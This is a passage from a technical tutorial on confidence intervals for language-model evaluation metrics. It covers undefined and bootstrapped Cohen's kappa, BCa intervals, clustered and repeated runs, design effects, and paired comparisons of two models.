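Kappa is 0/0 when all the true labels and predictions in a resample are the same label, because accuracy and chance agreement are then both 1. If m items lie outside the most common agreement cell of the confusion matrix, this happens in roughly e^−m of resamples. In the skewed test m is 12, so the problem practically never arises, but it does arise when nearly all items fall in that cell.

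In an invented test of 30 items, the model and the ground truth agree on A for 29 items and on B for one, so kappa is 1. The B item is missing from 36% of resamples, where kappa is undefined, and kappa is 1 in all the others. The interval therefore depends on how the evaluator handles the undefined values.

| Rule | Percentile interval |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 1 to 1 |
| Score them as 1 | 1 to 1 |
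| Score them as 0 | 0 to 1 |

Dropping the undefined resamples leaves only those that include the B item, so a single correct answer on B supports a claim of perfect agreement. Scoring the undefined resamples as 1 has the same result. Scoring them as 0 is safer, because the interval then reflects how little one B item can establish. Zero is also the kappa of any model that always gives the same answer when the truth varies. The choice of 0 is still a convention, and if more than about 1% of the resamples are undefined, the ends of the interval may depend on it. In that case, the evaluator should publish the share of undefined resamples or leave the kappa interval out.

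Software also makes this choice, sometimes without the user noticing. In Python, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* returns "not a number" with a warning when kappa is undefined, and since version 1.9 the user can specify a value to return instead. If a later step ignores missing values when computing percentiles, it effectively drops the resamples where kappa is undefined.

The same function can miscalculate weighted kappa on a resample. Unless the user supplies the list of labels, it builds one from the labels in the data it receives. If "no change" is missing from a resample, "decrease" and "increase" become neighbours, and an error between them counts as one step instead of two. Numeric codes don't prevent this, so the bootstrap code has to pass the full list every time.

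Papers can also report an undefined kappa as 1.0. Chang, Shi and Zang (2026), in *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring*, built a list of dialect terms from messages to a Chinese power company and had a language model judge them. A human expert labelled the same 46 terms to check the model. Both marked all 46 as dialect, and the abstract reports a kappa of 1.0 and perfect agreement. The paper does label the value degenerate in its results table and warn in the text that it carries little information. Cohen's formula gives 0/0 here. The data do support an agreement rate of 46 out of 46, with a Wilson interval of 92% to 100%. In *From Judgments to Issues*, both annotators gave every issue a 5 on one rating, and the paper reported the statistics as undefined.

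Chang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.0, for a second label, whether a term concerned electricity. The judge and the expert disagreed on two terms, once in each direction. These figures fit a table in which they agreed on 37 negatives and 7 positives. The large-sample formula gives 0.64 to 1.05 for that table, so the published upper end is probably the formula's value cut off at 1. The percentile bootstrap would also reach 1, because 13% of resamples contain neither disagreement. Neither upper end should be taken literally, since the judge and the expert did disagree.

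### The BCa interval

Efron introduced the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval in 1987. It uses the same resamples as the percentile interval but takes its endpoints from different percentiles, which depend on two numbers computed from the data.

The bias term measures whether the resampled values are centred on the observed score. The evaluator finds the share of them that lie below it and converts that share to a position on the normal curve:

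z₀ = Φ⁻¹( share of resampled values below the observed value )

If exactly half of the resampled kappas lie below the observed kappa, z₀ is 0. In the 60-item data, about 51% lie below the observed kappa of 0.553, so z₀ is about 0.025.

The acceleration measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes, which is closely related to skewness. To estimate it, the evaluator leaves out one item at a time and recomputes the metric, which gives n leave-one-out values. With θ₍ᵢ₎ for the value without item i and θ̄ for their average,

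a = Σ(θ̄ − θ₍ᵢ₎)³ / ( 6 [ Σ(θ̄ − θ₍ᵢ₎)² ]^1.5 )

For the merged table this takes only nine calculations, one per cell. Kappa is 0.549 without one of the correct "up" items, 0.539 without one of the correct "no change" items and 0.574 without the one "up" item that the model called "down". Weighting each of the nine kappas by its cell count gives a = −0.018.

The lower end of the interval is then the resampled value at the percentile

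Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

and the upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. When z₀ and a are both 0, these are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For the 60 items they are the 2.4th and 97.4th, which moves the ends by about 0.002. The two corrections nearly cancel, and BCa was not worth the trouble here.

The interval changes more in the skewed test. About 53% of the resampled kappas lie below the observed 0.232, and the acceleration a is 0.077, so BCa uses roughly the 6th and 99th percentiles. This moves the interval from about [−0.06, 0.55] to about [−0.05, 0.64]. The lower end barely changes because the 6th percentile still falls among the 13% of resamples without an agreed B item.

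The acceleration in that example depends almost entirely on the two agreed B items. Leaving out one of them lowers kappa from 0.23 to 0.11, while leaving out an agreed A item changes it by less than 0.001. If the model had missed one of the two B items, kappa would have been 0.10 and the acceleration would have been 0.13 instead of 0.077. Indeed also warns in its appendix on kappa that, because BCa estimates its corrections from the data, they are noisiest in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

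### Evidence on coverage

Indeed's simulation is the most direct evidence on kappa for language models. With one run per item, the percentile bootstrap and the formula both had coverage close to 95%. With five runs per item, Indeed resampled each item together with all its runs and added BCa to that method.

| Items | Percentile | BCa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| 200 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
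| 400 | 95.4% | 95.6% |

BCa raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Each gain is within the simulation error of about half a point, but coverage rose in every setting, so Indeed considers the effect real. At 400 items, the increase moved coverage slightly further from 95%. BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy.

Each of the four simulated labels accounts for 21% to 31% of the items, and the confusion matrix implies a true kappa of 0.597, far from both 0 and 1. The results therefore provide little evidence about a label that appears three times.

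Other studies support BCa more strongly, but none settles the question for kappa with rare labels. *Confidence intervals for the kappa parameter, with application to the semiconductor industry* simulated conditions closer to the hard case, with a true kappa near 1, more than two categories and uneven labels. None of the five methods it compared was consistently best, but a bias-corrected bootstrap generally performed well, as did a formula based on a square root transformation, which takes less computation. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that BCa had higher coverage than the percentile interval at all nine sample sizes tested. It covered averages of image segmentation scores and two classification metrics, not kappa, and its results show that a difference exists but not that it is large.

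The best-known simulations with fewer items concern coefficients related to kappa that allow more than two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows any fixed number of raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated 81 scenarios that combined 50, 100 or 200 items, 3, 5 or 10 raters, and 2, 3 or 5 categories. The true values of the coefficients lay between 0.40 and 0.93. Each scenario had 1,000 data sets, with 1,000 bootstrap resamples of each.

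The bootstrap intervals for both statistics had coverage close to 95%. Median coverage approached 95% as the number of items grew and was quite close at 200 items. Coverage was lower with three raters than with five or ten. The formula interval for Fleiss' kappa usually had low coverage, even with 1,000 items. Zapf and colleagues explain that its standard error is valid only when the true kappa is 0. This is the confusion of two standard errors described above, and adding items doesn't correct it.

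This was the second faulty standard error for Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss published the first in 1971, and he and his colleagues declared it incorrect in 1979, as *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* recounts. These errors and Cohen's 1960 mistake are a fair argument for the bootstrap, because an evaluator who resamples whole items doesn't rely on a special formula that could be wrong.

Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha draws from a table of pairs of ratings instead of drawing items with all their ratings, and it holds the expected disagreement fixed. Its median coverage was 60% in Zapf and colleagues' trial with 100 items. The more likely cause is that drawing pairs treats several judgments of one item as independent evidence, since holding chance agreement fixed made little difference for the 60 invented items. Researchers still use the method. *Appreciation of singing and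 speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, a study of listeners' tastes, used an R package that implements it, with 100 resamples, and reported the average of the resampled values as its alpha.

In Zapf and colleagues' data, four pathologists classified 50 breast cancer biopsies. For estrogen status, Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, with a formula interval of 0.76 to 0.99 and a bootstrap interval of 0.65 to 1.00. The formula interval implies that the true value is at least 0.76, which the bootstrap interval doesn't support. A review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, now recommends the bootstrap for this statistic and points readers to Zapf and colleagues' code. However, their simulations did not include very uneven labels or raters who use the labels at different rates, the conditions that cause the most problems for kappa.

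There is less evidence for samples of fewer than 50 items. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* studied a version of kappa for tasks in which raters mark whatever findings they see, so the number of findings that both raters left unmarked is unknown. At 20 items, three formula intervals had coverage between 93% and 98%. This version of kappa is a type of proportion for which Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals are suitable. Cohen's kappa is not that type of proportion, but the comparison is still useful because Cohen's kappa approaches this version when one label is much more common than the other. Both are then close to F1 for the rare label, which suggests adding one count to each cell, as in the previous section.

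*Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024), which compares weighted kappas of two diagnostic tests, found that intervals could fail with 25 to 50 patients. Adding 0.5 to every cell improved coverage, but most of the intervals that failed without this correction could still fail with it.

Exact methods guarantee coverage but give wider intervals. *Exact one-sided confidence limits for Cohen's kappa as a measurement of agreement* points out that neither the formula nor the bootstrap guarantees its stated coverage. For two raters and two labels, it adjusts the limits from four approximate intervals until they reach it. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) presents a more general exact method for statistics computed from category counts, such as kappa. In its tests on a measure of how similar two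 distributions are, the bootstrap had very poor coverage in small to moderate samples, while the exact method reached at least 95% throughout and was often well above it. The exact intervals were wide, although some covered as little as a fifth of the possible range with only 10 or 20 observations.

### Fifteen exam answers

A wide interval can accurately reflect the uncertainty in the data. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36. Bootstrapping the answers with 5,000 resamples gave an interval of −0.09 to 0.71, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

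The interval is wide because of three answers to the same question. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules do not cover that case. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without those three answers, alpha is 0.73. By the formula for rare features, a resample misses all three with probability (12/15)^15 = 3.5%, so the upper end of 0.71 comes from resamples that contain few or none of them. The examiners' measured agreement depends on how often such answers occur, and 15 answers are too few to estimate that frequency.

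A panel of three language models graded the same answers with an alpha of 0.77 and an interval of 0.54 to 0.91. Their interval is narrower because all three gave the contested answers similar marks, middling to good and close to those of most examiners. The high alpha therefore reflects agreement among the models, not that they captured the minority view.

Even the examiners' interval is probably too narrow, because resampling the 15 answers one by one treats them as independent, although they come from five candidates and three questions.

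### Verbal labels

On Landis and Koch's scale, the invented kappa of 0.553 is "moderate", but its interval runs from 0.376 ("fair") to 0.729 ("substantial"). The average interval with 100 items in Indeed's simulation is wider than the scale's middle bands, which are 0.20 wide, so it cannot fit inside one of them. More items don't always help. The true kappa in that simulation, 0.597, is almost on the line between "moderate" and "substantial", so even with 400 items about half of all tests would give a "moderate" kappa and half a "substantial" one.

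Labeling a single kappa value with a word such as "slight" hides its uncertainty. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Weighted kappa over the 17 risks it could measure was 0.20, with a 90% interval of −0.16 to 0.57. The paper notes that 0.20 falls in the "slight" band but bases its conclusion on the interval, which includes 0. Relying on the interval is better, but this one also includes values in the "moderate" band, so it is not firm evidence that agreement is weak.

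An evaluator who needs a threshold can compare it with the lower end of the interval. Zapf and colleagues require a lower limit above 0.6 to show substantial reliability. Chang and colleagues' judge, with a lower end of 0.64, narrowly meets the criterion for substantial reliability, and by the same method the model in the invented data has shown at least "fair" agreement. The evaluator should set the threshold beforehand. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which tested whether language models can diagnose why students fail at maths, fixed 0.70 in advance as a benchmark for interpretation, not a universal standard, and bootstrapped the items for its intervals.

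In quantitative ethnography, which counts coded themes in texts and conversations, critics have argued that kappa isn't valid without much larger samples than the field normally uses. *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, by He, Baker and colleagues, replies that this conclusion rests on overly conservative assumptions, which among other things ignore the amount of error in a kappa estimate. A confidence interval takes that error into account. The interval for a kappa of 0.90 from a modest sample may lie well above 0.60, while the interval for a kappa of 0.65 from a much larger sample may include 0.60, so a fixed minimum sample size is a poor substitute for computing the interval.

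## Repeated runs and grouped items

The intervals so far assume that items are drawn independently, but many evaluations break that assumption. An evaluator may run the model five times on every item, collect thirty texts from each of twenty authors, or write ten paraphrases of one question. Results within a group, or cluster, tend to be similar. Five answers to one hard question are often all wrong, so they provide less information than answers to five different questions.

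The bootstrap should therefore resample the units that the evaluator sampled independently, keeping all of each unit's results together. In these examples the units are the item, the author and the original question behind the paraphrases. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) explains that resampling generates new data by imitating the process that produced the real data, so the resampling scheme should follow that process.

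Intervals that ignore authorship can cover the true rate too rarely when the evaluator samples people first and then takes several texts from each, but they work well when the evaluator draws texts directly from the whole pool. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that did better on some people's texts than on others'. These ordinary intervals covered the true rate about 95% of the time when the test set was 1,200 texts drawn from the whole pool, but only about 65% of the time when Anglin drew 5 to 50 people and took about 30 texts from each.

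Some clusters are easy to overlook. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) advises evaluators to label each problem's source, which may be a template, a code repository, a passage or an original item that was altered to make several versions. If all the questions are about one passage, there is only one cluster, and resampling can't show how the model would do on other passages.

### The design effect

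The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W)

Here σ²_B is the variance between clusters and σ²_W is the variance within them. If the model always gets an item right or always gets it wrong, for every item, ρ is 1 and a second run adds no information. If the model has the same chance of success on every item, ρ is 0 and each additional run adds as much information as a new item.

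The survey statistician Leslie Kish derived what this does to the variance of an average. With B results in each cluster, the variance is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Suppose the evaluator runs the model five times on each of the 60 invented items, 220 of the 300 answers are right, and ρ is 0.6. Treating the 300 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.733 × 0.267 / 300) = 0.026 and an interval of 0.683 to 0.783. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, so the real standard error is √3.4 = 1.84 times as large, or 0.047, and the interval is 0.641 to 0.826. The 300 answers give about as much information as 300/3.4 = 88 independent ones. By the normal approximation, the narrower interval would cover the target quantity about 71% of the time.

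When clusters are large, even a small ρ greatly reduces the coverage of an interval that ignores them. In Anglin's simulation, ρ was about 0.11 and each person wrote 30 texts, which gives a design effect of 4.2. That alone would lower the coverage of an interval that ignores authorship to about 66%, close to the 65% observed.

For a proportion, the evaluator can correct a formula interval for clustering by replacing n with an effective sample size. Anglin divides n by the design effect and then multiplies by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier of a t interval with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. For a classifier that is right on 90% of 600 texts by 20 authors, with ρ = 0.11, the design effect reduces the sample size from 600 to 143, and the t correction reduces it further to 126. The Wilson interval is then 0.835 to 0.941, compared with 0.873 to 0.922 for 600 independent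 texts.

### Five ways to resample repeated runs

Indeed tested how to resample when a model answers each item several times, using the same simulated model and the same numbers of trials and resamples as for kappa. The target was the accuracy of a single run, 70%. The table gives the results for accuracy on 200 items with five runs each.

| Method | What goes into a resample | Coverage | Width |
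|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | Redrawn items, each with all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Hierarchical (two-level) bootstrap | Redrawn items, then five runs redrawn within each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Single draw | Redrawn items, one random run from each | 100% | 0.127 |
| Majority answer | Redrawn items, each with its commonest label | 0% | 0.089 |
| Normal formula | No resampling | 94.7% | 0.059 |

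With one run per item, the ordinary bootstrap interval had 96.0% coverage and a width of 0.127. Using five runs per item with the cluster bootstrap reduced the width by more than half.

Drawing a single run per item resembles deployment, where a system usually answers once, but the reported score averages all five runs. Because each resample contains only one run per item, the interval describes a noisier score than the one reported and is as wide as if the evaluator had run each item only once.

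Redrawing runs within items is a subtler mistake, because it adds the model's randomness a second time. The item averages already include that randomness, since they differ partly because some items happened to get lucky runs. Keeping each item's five runs together therefore doesn't hide it.

For accuracy, the cluster bootstrap amounts to averaging the runs on each item and resampling the averages. The normal formula uses the same averages, and its interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the averages and N is the number of items. Both methods work for any value of ρ, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it.

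All of this assumes that the runs on a given item are independent. If a service returns a cached copy of its previous answer, the runs are not independent, and the model looks more consistent than it is. Repeated runs can still be useful at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the model's choice of words, because differences in hardware and batching can change the output, according to Indeed.

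### The majority answer is a different quantity

The majority method has a coverage of 0% because it estimates the accuracy of a different system. Take two labels and a model that is right 70% of the time on every item. The majority of three runs is right when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

An interval around 0.78 is not useful when the target is 0.70. The confusion matrix in Indeed's four-label simulation implies that the most common of five answers is right about 88% of the time. Coverage was 95.3% with two runs, but only because breaking ties at random makes the majority vote of two runs equivalent to a single run. It fell to 6.7% with three runs.

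If the deployed system takes a majority vote, the majority answer is the right thing to score. A vote over five runs then gives one result per item, so averaging out the vote's randomness takes several votes per item.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much accuracy after voting across runs can differ from the average accuracy of single runs. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%, voting over enough runs takes both to about 100%, and the 30-point gap disappears. Voting can also lower the score on an item where the model's most common answer is wrong, because more votes make failure nearly certain, while the average of single runs still gives credit for occasional correct answers.

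### Why extra runs stop helping

With N items and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var = (σ²_B + σ²_W/k) / N

More items shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second. The standard error, and with it the width of the interval, is therefore multiplied by

√( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k )

compared with one run per item. As k grows, this factor falls towards √ρ and no further.

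| ρ | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Using five times as many items would multiply the width by 0.45, whatever ρ is. The first row is from Indeed's simulation, where the observed factors for three and five runs were 0.59 and 0.47, matching the predictions. Its ρ is low because the simulated model's chance of success depends only on the true label and varies only from 62% to 77% between labels. Real items differ much more in difficulty. On real data, Indeed measured ρ for the difference between two ways of prompting the same model and found values from about 0 to 0.89.

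The same applies to clusters of related problems. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark that generates problems from templates by changing names and numbers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* found a ρ of 0.74 for this benchmark, and going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. A team with only 20 templates would need more templates to reduce it much. Anglin gives a similar example for hand-labelled texts with a true rate of 0.90 and ρ = 0.1. With 400 texts, the interval extends 4.3 points either side if each author wrote 10 of them, and 9.3 points if each wrote 50.

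If model calls are the only expense, one run per item is best as long as unused items remain. The budget fixes the total number of calls, N × k, and therefore σ²_W/(Nk), so only σ²_B/N can still be reduced, by increasing N. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) compares 100 items with 4 trials each against 10 items with 40 trials each. Both designs use 400 trials, but when the variance between items is five times the variance within them, the first has a standard error 68% lower.

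New items usually cost something, though, because somebody has to write and label them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, derives the best number of runs when preparing an item costs c_p and one run costs c_g:

k = √( (σ²_W / σ²_B) × (c_p / c_g) )

If preparing an item costs ten times as much as a run and ρ is 0.6, the optimal number of runs per item is 2.6, so two or three are about right. At ρ = 0.9 the optimum is 1.05, so repeated runs aren't worth the money.

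Once a benchmark's items are used up, the evaluator can still vary the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where differences between items explained about 80% of the variance. Adding items helped only until they ran out. Spending calls on new items first and then on different prompt wordings, instead of repeats, roughly halved the error. Different wordings average out the effect of any one prompt, but they don't replace missing items.

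Repeats are more valuable when the evaluator is measuring performance only on the benchmark's own items. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between tasks and repeated runs, and use the disagreement between runs on one task to limit the estimation error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6% with the same budget of 1,100 outputs. Disagreement between runs doesn't show how the model would do on tasks outside the benchmark, so the gain appears to apply to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

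### How much models vary between runs

Wang calls the two terms of the variance formula prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. He measured them on millions of question-level results, mostly to compare pairs of models with similar scores. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise tended to be larger.

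That finding is consistent with the MMLU result, in which variation between items dominates, because the MMLU result is for a single model's score, which includes all the variation in question difficulty. Wang subtracts one model's score from another's. The same questions are hard for similar models, so the subtraction cancels most of that variation and leaves the run-to-run noise.

Wang's data also give a rough ρ for a single score. He found that the model's chance of success closely follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, where p is its overall accuracy. This distribution puts many questions near 0 or 1 and few in between. Half of the variance of a single answer then lies between questions, so ρ is 0.5 and more runs can narrow the interval by at most 29%. Better models split questions more sharply into ones they get right and ones they get wrong, so their ρ is higher. A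 model that guesses on a multiple-choice test has about the same chance on every question, so its ρ is close to 0.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same. A ρ estimated at one temperature may therefore be wrong for another.

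Evaluators often run the whole benchmark five times and report the standard deviation of the five scores. Used as an error bar for the score, this standard deviation leaves out data noise. Wang criticises the paper behind Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Five total scores also give a poor estimate of prediction noise. A better method computes the variance between runs separately for each question and averages the results. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals has about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

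To estimate ρ from k runs, the evaluator needs a correction for the noise in the item averages. With p̂_i for the share of right answers on item i,

σ²_W = k/(k − 1) × average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

σ²_B = variance of the p̂_i − σ²_W/k

Without the subtraction, five runs of a model that has the same chance of answering each item correctly would give an estimated ρ of about 0.2 instead of 0, because chance alone makes the item averages differ. Adding items doesn't remove this bias. On a mathematics benchmark with five runs per question, Wang found that skipping the correction left a relative error of about 70% in the paired variances, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

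The subtraction can produce a slightly negative estimate of σ²_B, which evaluators usually set to 0. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) recommends resampling whole clusters to get a confidence interval for ρ. If the evaluator also resamples within clusters, the same observation can appear twice in one cluster, making the cluster look more uniform than it is.

Estimating ρ also requires a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* suggests a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. Its GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for the 100-problem evaluation it was meant to plan. Such a pilot is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimate across many evaluations or can get ρ without new model calls, from earlier systems' published results on the same items.

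### One level or two

Sources give conflicting advice on the two-level bootstrap. In Indeed's analysis, it produced needlessly wide intervals. Anglin recommends the method when each author contributes many texts, and D'Oro and colleagues found that their agent benchmark needed resampling at every level.

Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, proved that the cluster bootstrap is consistent under two different models of clustered data, which means that it gets the variance right as the number of clusters grows. The two-level version adds a third term to the variance:

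(σ²_B + σ²_W/k + σ²_W(k − 1)/k²) / N

The last term is the run noise counted again, and it matters most when ρ and k are both small. For Indeed's settings (ρ = 0.025, k = 5), the formula makes the two-level interval 1.31 times as wide as the cluster interval, and the published widths have the same ratio. With ρ = 0.6 and the same k, the two-level interval would be only 5% wider than the cluster interval.

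The cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, because its effective sample size is the number of clusters. It then has the small-sample weaknesses that Hesterberg described for partial-credit scores. With 20 authors, the interval is about 9% too narrow, even if each wrote a thousand texts. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2007) reports the same weakness in regression, where standard tests that allow for clustering can produce too many significant results with 5 to 30 clusters.

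The next table shows both errors. The relative widths are calculated from the formulas above, with 1.00 as the correct width. The coverage figures are published results, and Anglin's are for versions with added pseudo-counts.

| Setting | Cluster: relative width | Cluster: coverage | Two-level: relative width | Two-level: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed: 200 items, 5 runs each | 0.99 | 95.2% | 1.30 | 98.9% |
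| Anglin: 20 people, about 30 texts each | 0.91 | 91.7% | 1.00 | 94.7% |
| Anglin: 20 people, about 3 texts each | 0.91 | around 95% | 1.11 | above 95% |

In the middle row, the two-level bootstrap is right because its excess cancels, by chance, the shortfall from having only 20 people. In the last row, the excess is larger than the shortfall. The cluster bootstrap does better there than its calculated width suggests, probably because of the pseudo-counts. Anglin adds one invented author with one right and one wrong answer, and those two answers have more effect among 60 texts than among 600.

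With 20 people and 30 texts each, Anglin got the same 94.7% coverage from a formula, the Agresti-Coull interval with the effective sample size and the t correction. Coverage was 93.0% without the t correction. The formula with the t correction is the better choice for a proportion because it corrects for the number of clusters directly and doesn't depend on two errors cancelling.

D'Oro and colleagues' benchmark has more levels. Each phone app has several scenarios (task templates such as sending money to a contact), each scenario has several configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. Their simulation had 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 attempts (rollouts) per configuration, for a total of 9,720 rollouts.

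| Levels redrawn | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The pattern follows from the settings, which D'Oro and colleagues took from real results. Success rates differed between scenarios in the same app with a standard deviation of about 0.25, since sending an email is much easier than finding and forwarding a particular thread. The standard deviation between configurations of one scenario was only about 0.05. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from having 8 scenarios per app, and a bootstrap that keeps those 8 fixed leaves out that uncertainty, however many rollouts it redraws.

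D'Oro and colleagues conclude that every level of resampling is needed, which goes further than this evidence supports. They add levels from the bottom up and never test redrawing scenarios alone, with all their configurations and rollouts attached. By the variance formula, that plain cluster bootstrap would cover about 93%, slightly below the nominal level because there are only 8 scenarios per app. The extra levels make up this shortfall, as in Anglin's middle row.

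In their additional simulations, redrawing all three levels gave wider intervals than necessary when scenarios differed little. With no real differences between scenarios within an app, this method had 100% coverage with a width of 0.061, while redrawing only scenarios and rollouts had the same coverage with a width of 0.024.

None of these schemes resamples the apps. D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps deliberately and treat them as fixed, so the interval describes performance on new scenarios in those apps, not on other apps. Treating a level as fixed is legitimate as long as the conclusion is limited to the items included at that level. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, recall a 1973 warning by the psycholinguist Herbert Clark. In his example, two researchers tested the same hypothesis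 on different sets of 20 words and got significant but contradictory results, because each had treated 20 words as if they were the whole language. Benito-Santos and colleagues prefer mixed-effects models, which are regressions that estimate the variation at each level explicitly. They suit designs where groups are crossed rather than nested, as when the same language models are tested on the same tasks under several conditions.

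An evaluator who only wants to measure accuracy on the benchmark's own items can treat those items as fixed and resample runs within each item. The interval then reflects only run-to-run noise. With five runs per item, it is about 11% too narrow because each item is resampled from only five values, and with one run it has zero width.

In most evaluations with repeated runs, the items are the sampled level and number in the dozens or hundreds, so the cluster bootstrap is the right default. If the items are grouped by passage or author, the evaluator should redraw the passages or authors, each with all its items and all their runs. With fewer than about 30 such groups, a proportion needs the formula interval with the t correction. F1 and kappa have no such formula. For them, Anglin's results favour the two-level bootstrap with pseudo-counts when each group is large, and the cluster bootstrap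 with pseudo-counts when groups hold about three results. However, Anglin simulated only proportions in grouped data.

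## Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators often need to know which of two models is better, and by how much. Suppose a second model, B, answers the same 60 invented items and gets the direction right on 38. The first model, A, got 44 right, so A's accuracy is higher by 6/60 = 0.10.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| A wrong | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 38 | 22 | 60 |

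The two models got the same result on each of 44 items, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the other 16, where only one model was right. Statisticians call these 16 items discordant.

### Resampling the difference

Each item now carries three labels: the ground truth, A's prediction and B's prediction. The evaluator repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw 60 item numbers at random, with replacement.
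2. Compute A's score and B's score on those same 60 items.
3. Subtract B's score from A's and store the difference.

The percentile interval for the paired difference between A and B runs from −0.033 to 0.233, so the data are compatible with B being slightly better and with A being far better.

If the code draws a separate list of items for each model, the interval widens to about −0.07 to 0.27. The formula for two independent scores gives the same interval, with a standard error of √(0.057² + 0.062²) = 0.084. This interval would be right if the models had answered different items, and it is the only one a reader can compute from two published scores alone.

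The two intervals differ because of the covariance term in the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

For a single item, the right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.196 for A and 0.232 for B, which sum to 0.428. If the models' successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.733 × 0.633 = 46.4% of items. They are both right on 55%, so the covariance is 0.550 − 0.464 = 0.086. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum gives a variance of 0.257 for the difference between the two scores. This lowers the standard error of the difference in accuracy from 0.084 to √(0.257/60) = 0.065. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 100 items per model for the same precision.

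The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate, and here the correlation is 0.40. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. Miller recommends pairing whenever practical, because even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

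An interval that includes zero does not show that the models are equal. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to choose a margin beforehand and show that the difference lies within it. *Concise-9B* (2026), which compares versions of a reasoning model, counts two systems as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the margin. For A and B that interval is about −0.01 to 0.21, so claiming equivalence would need a margin of more than 20 points.

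### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but overlap is weak evidence that the models perform alike. The Wilson intervals for A (0.61 to 0.83) and B (0.51 to 0.74) overlap.

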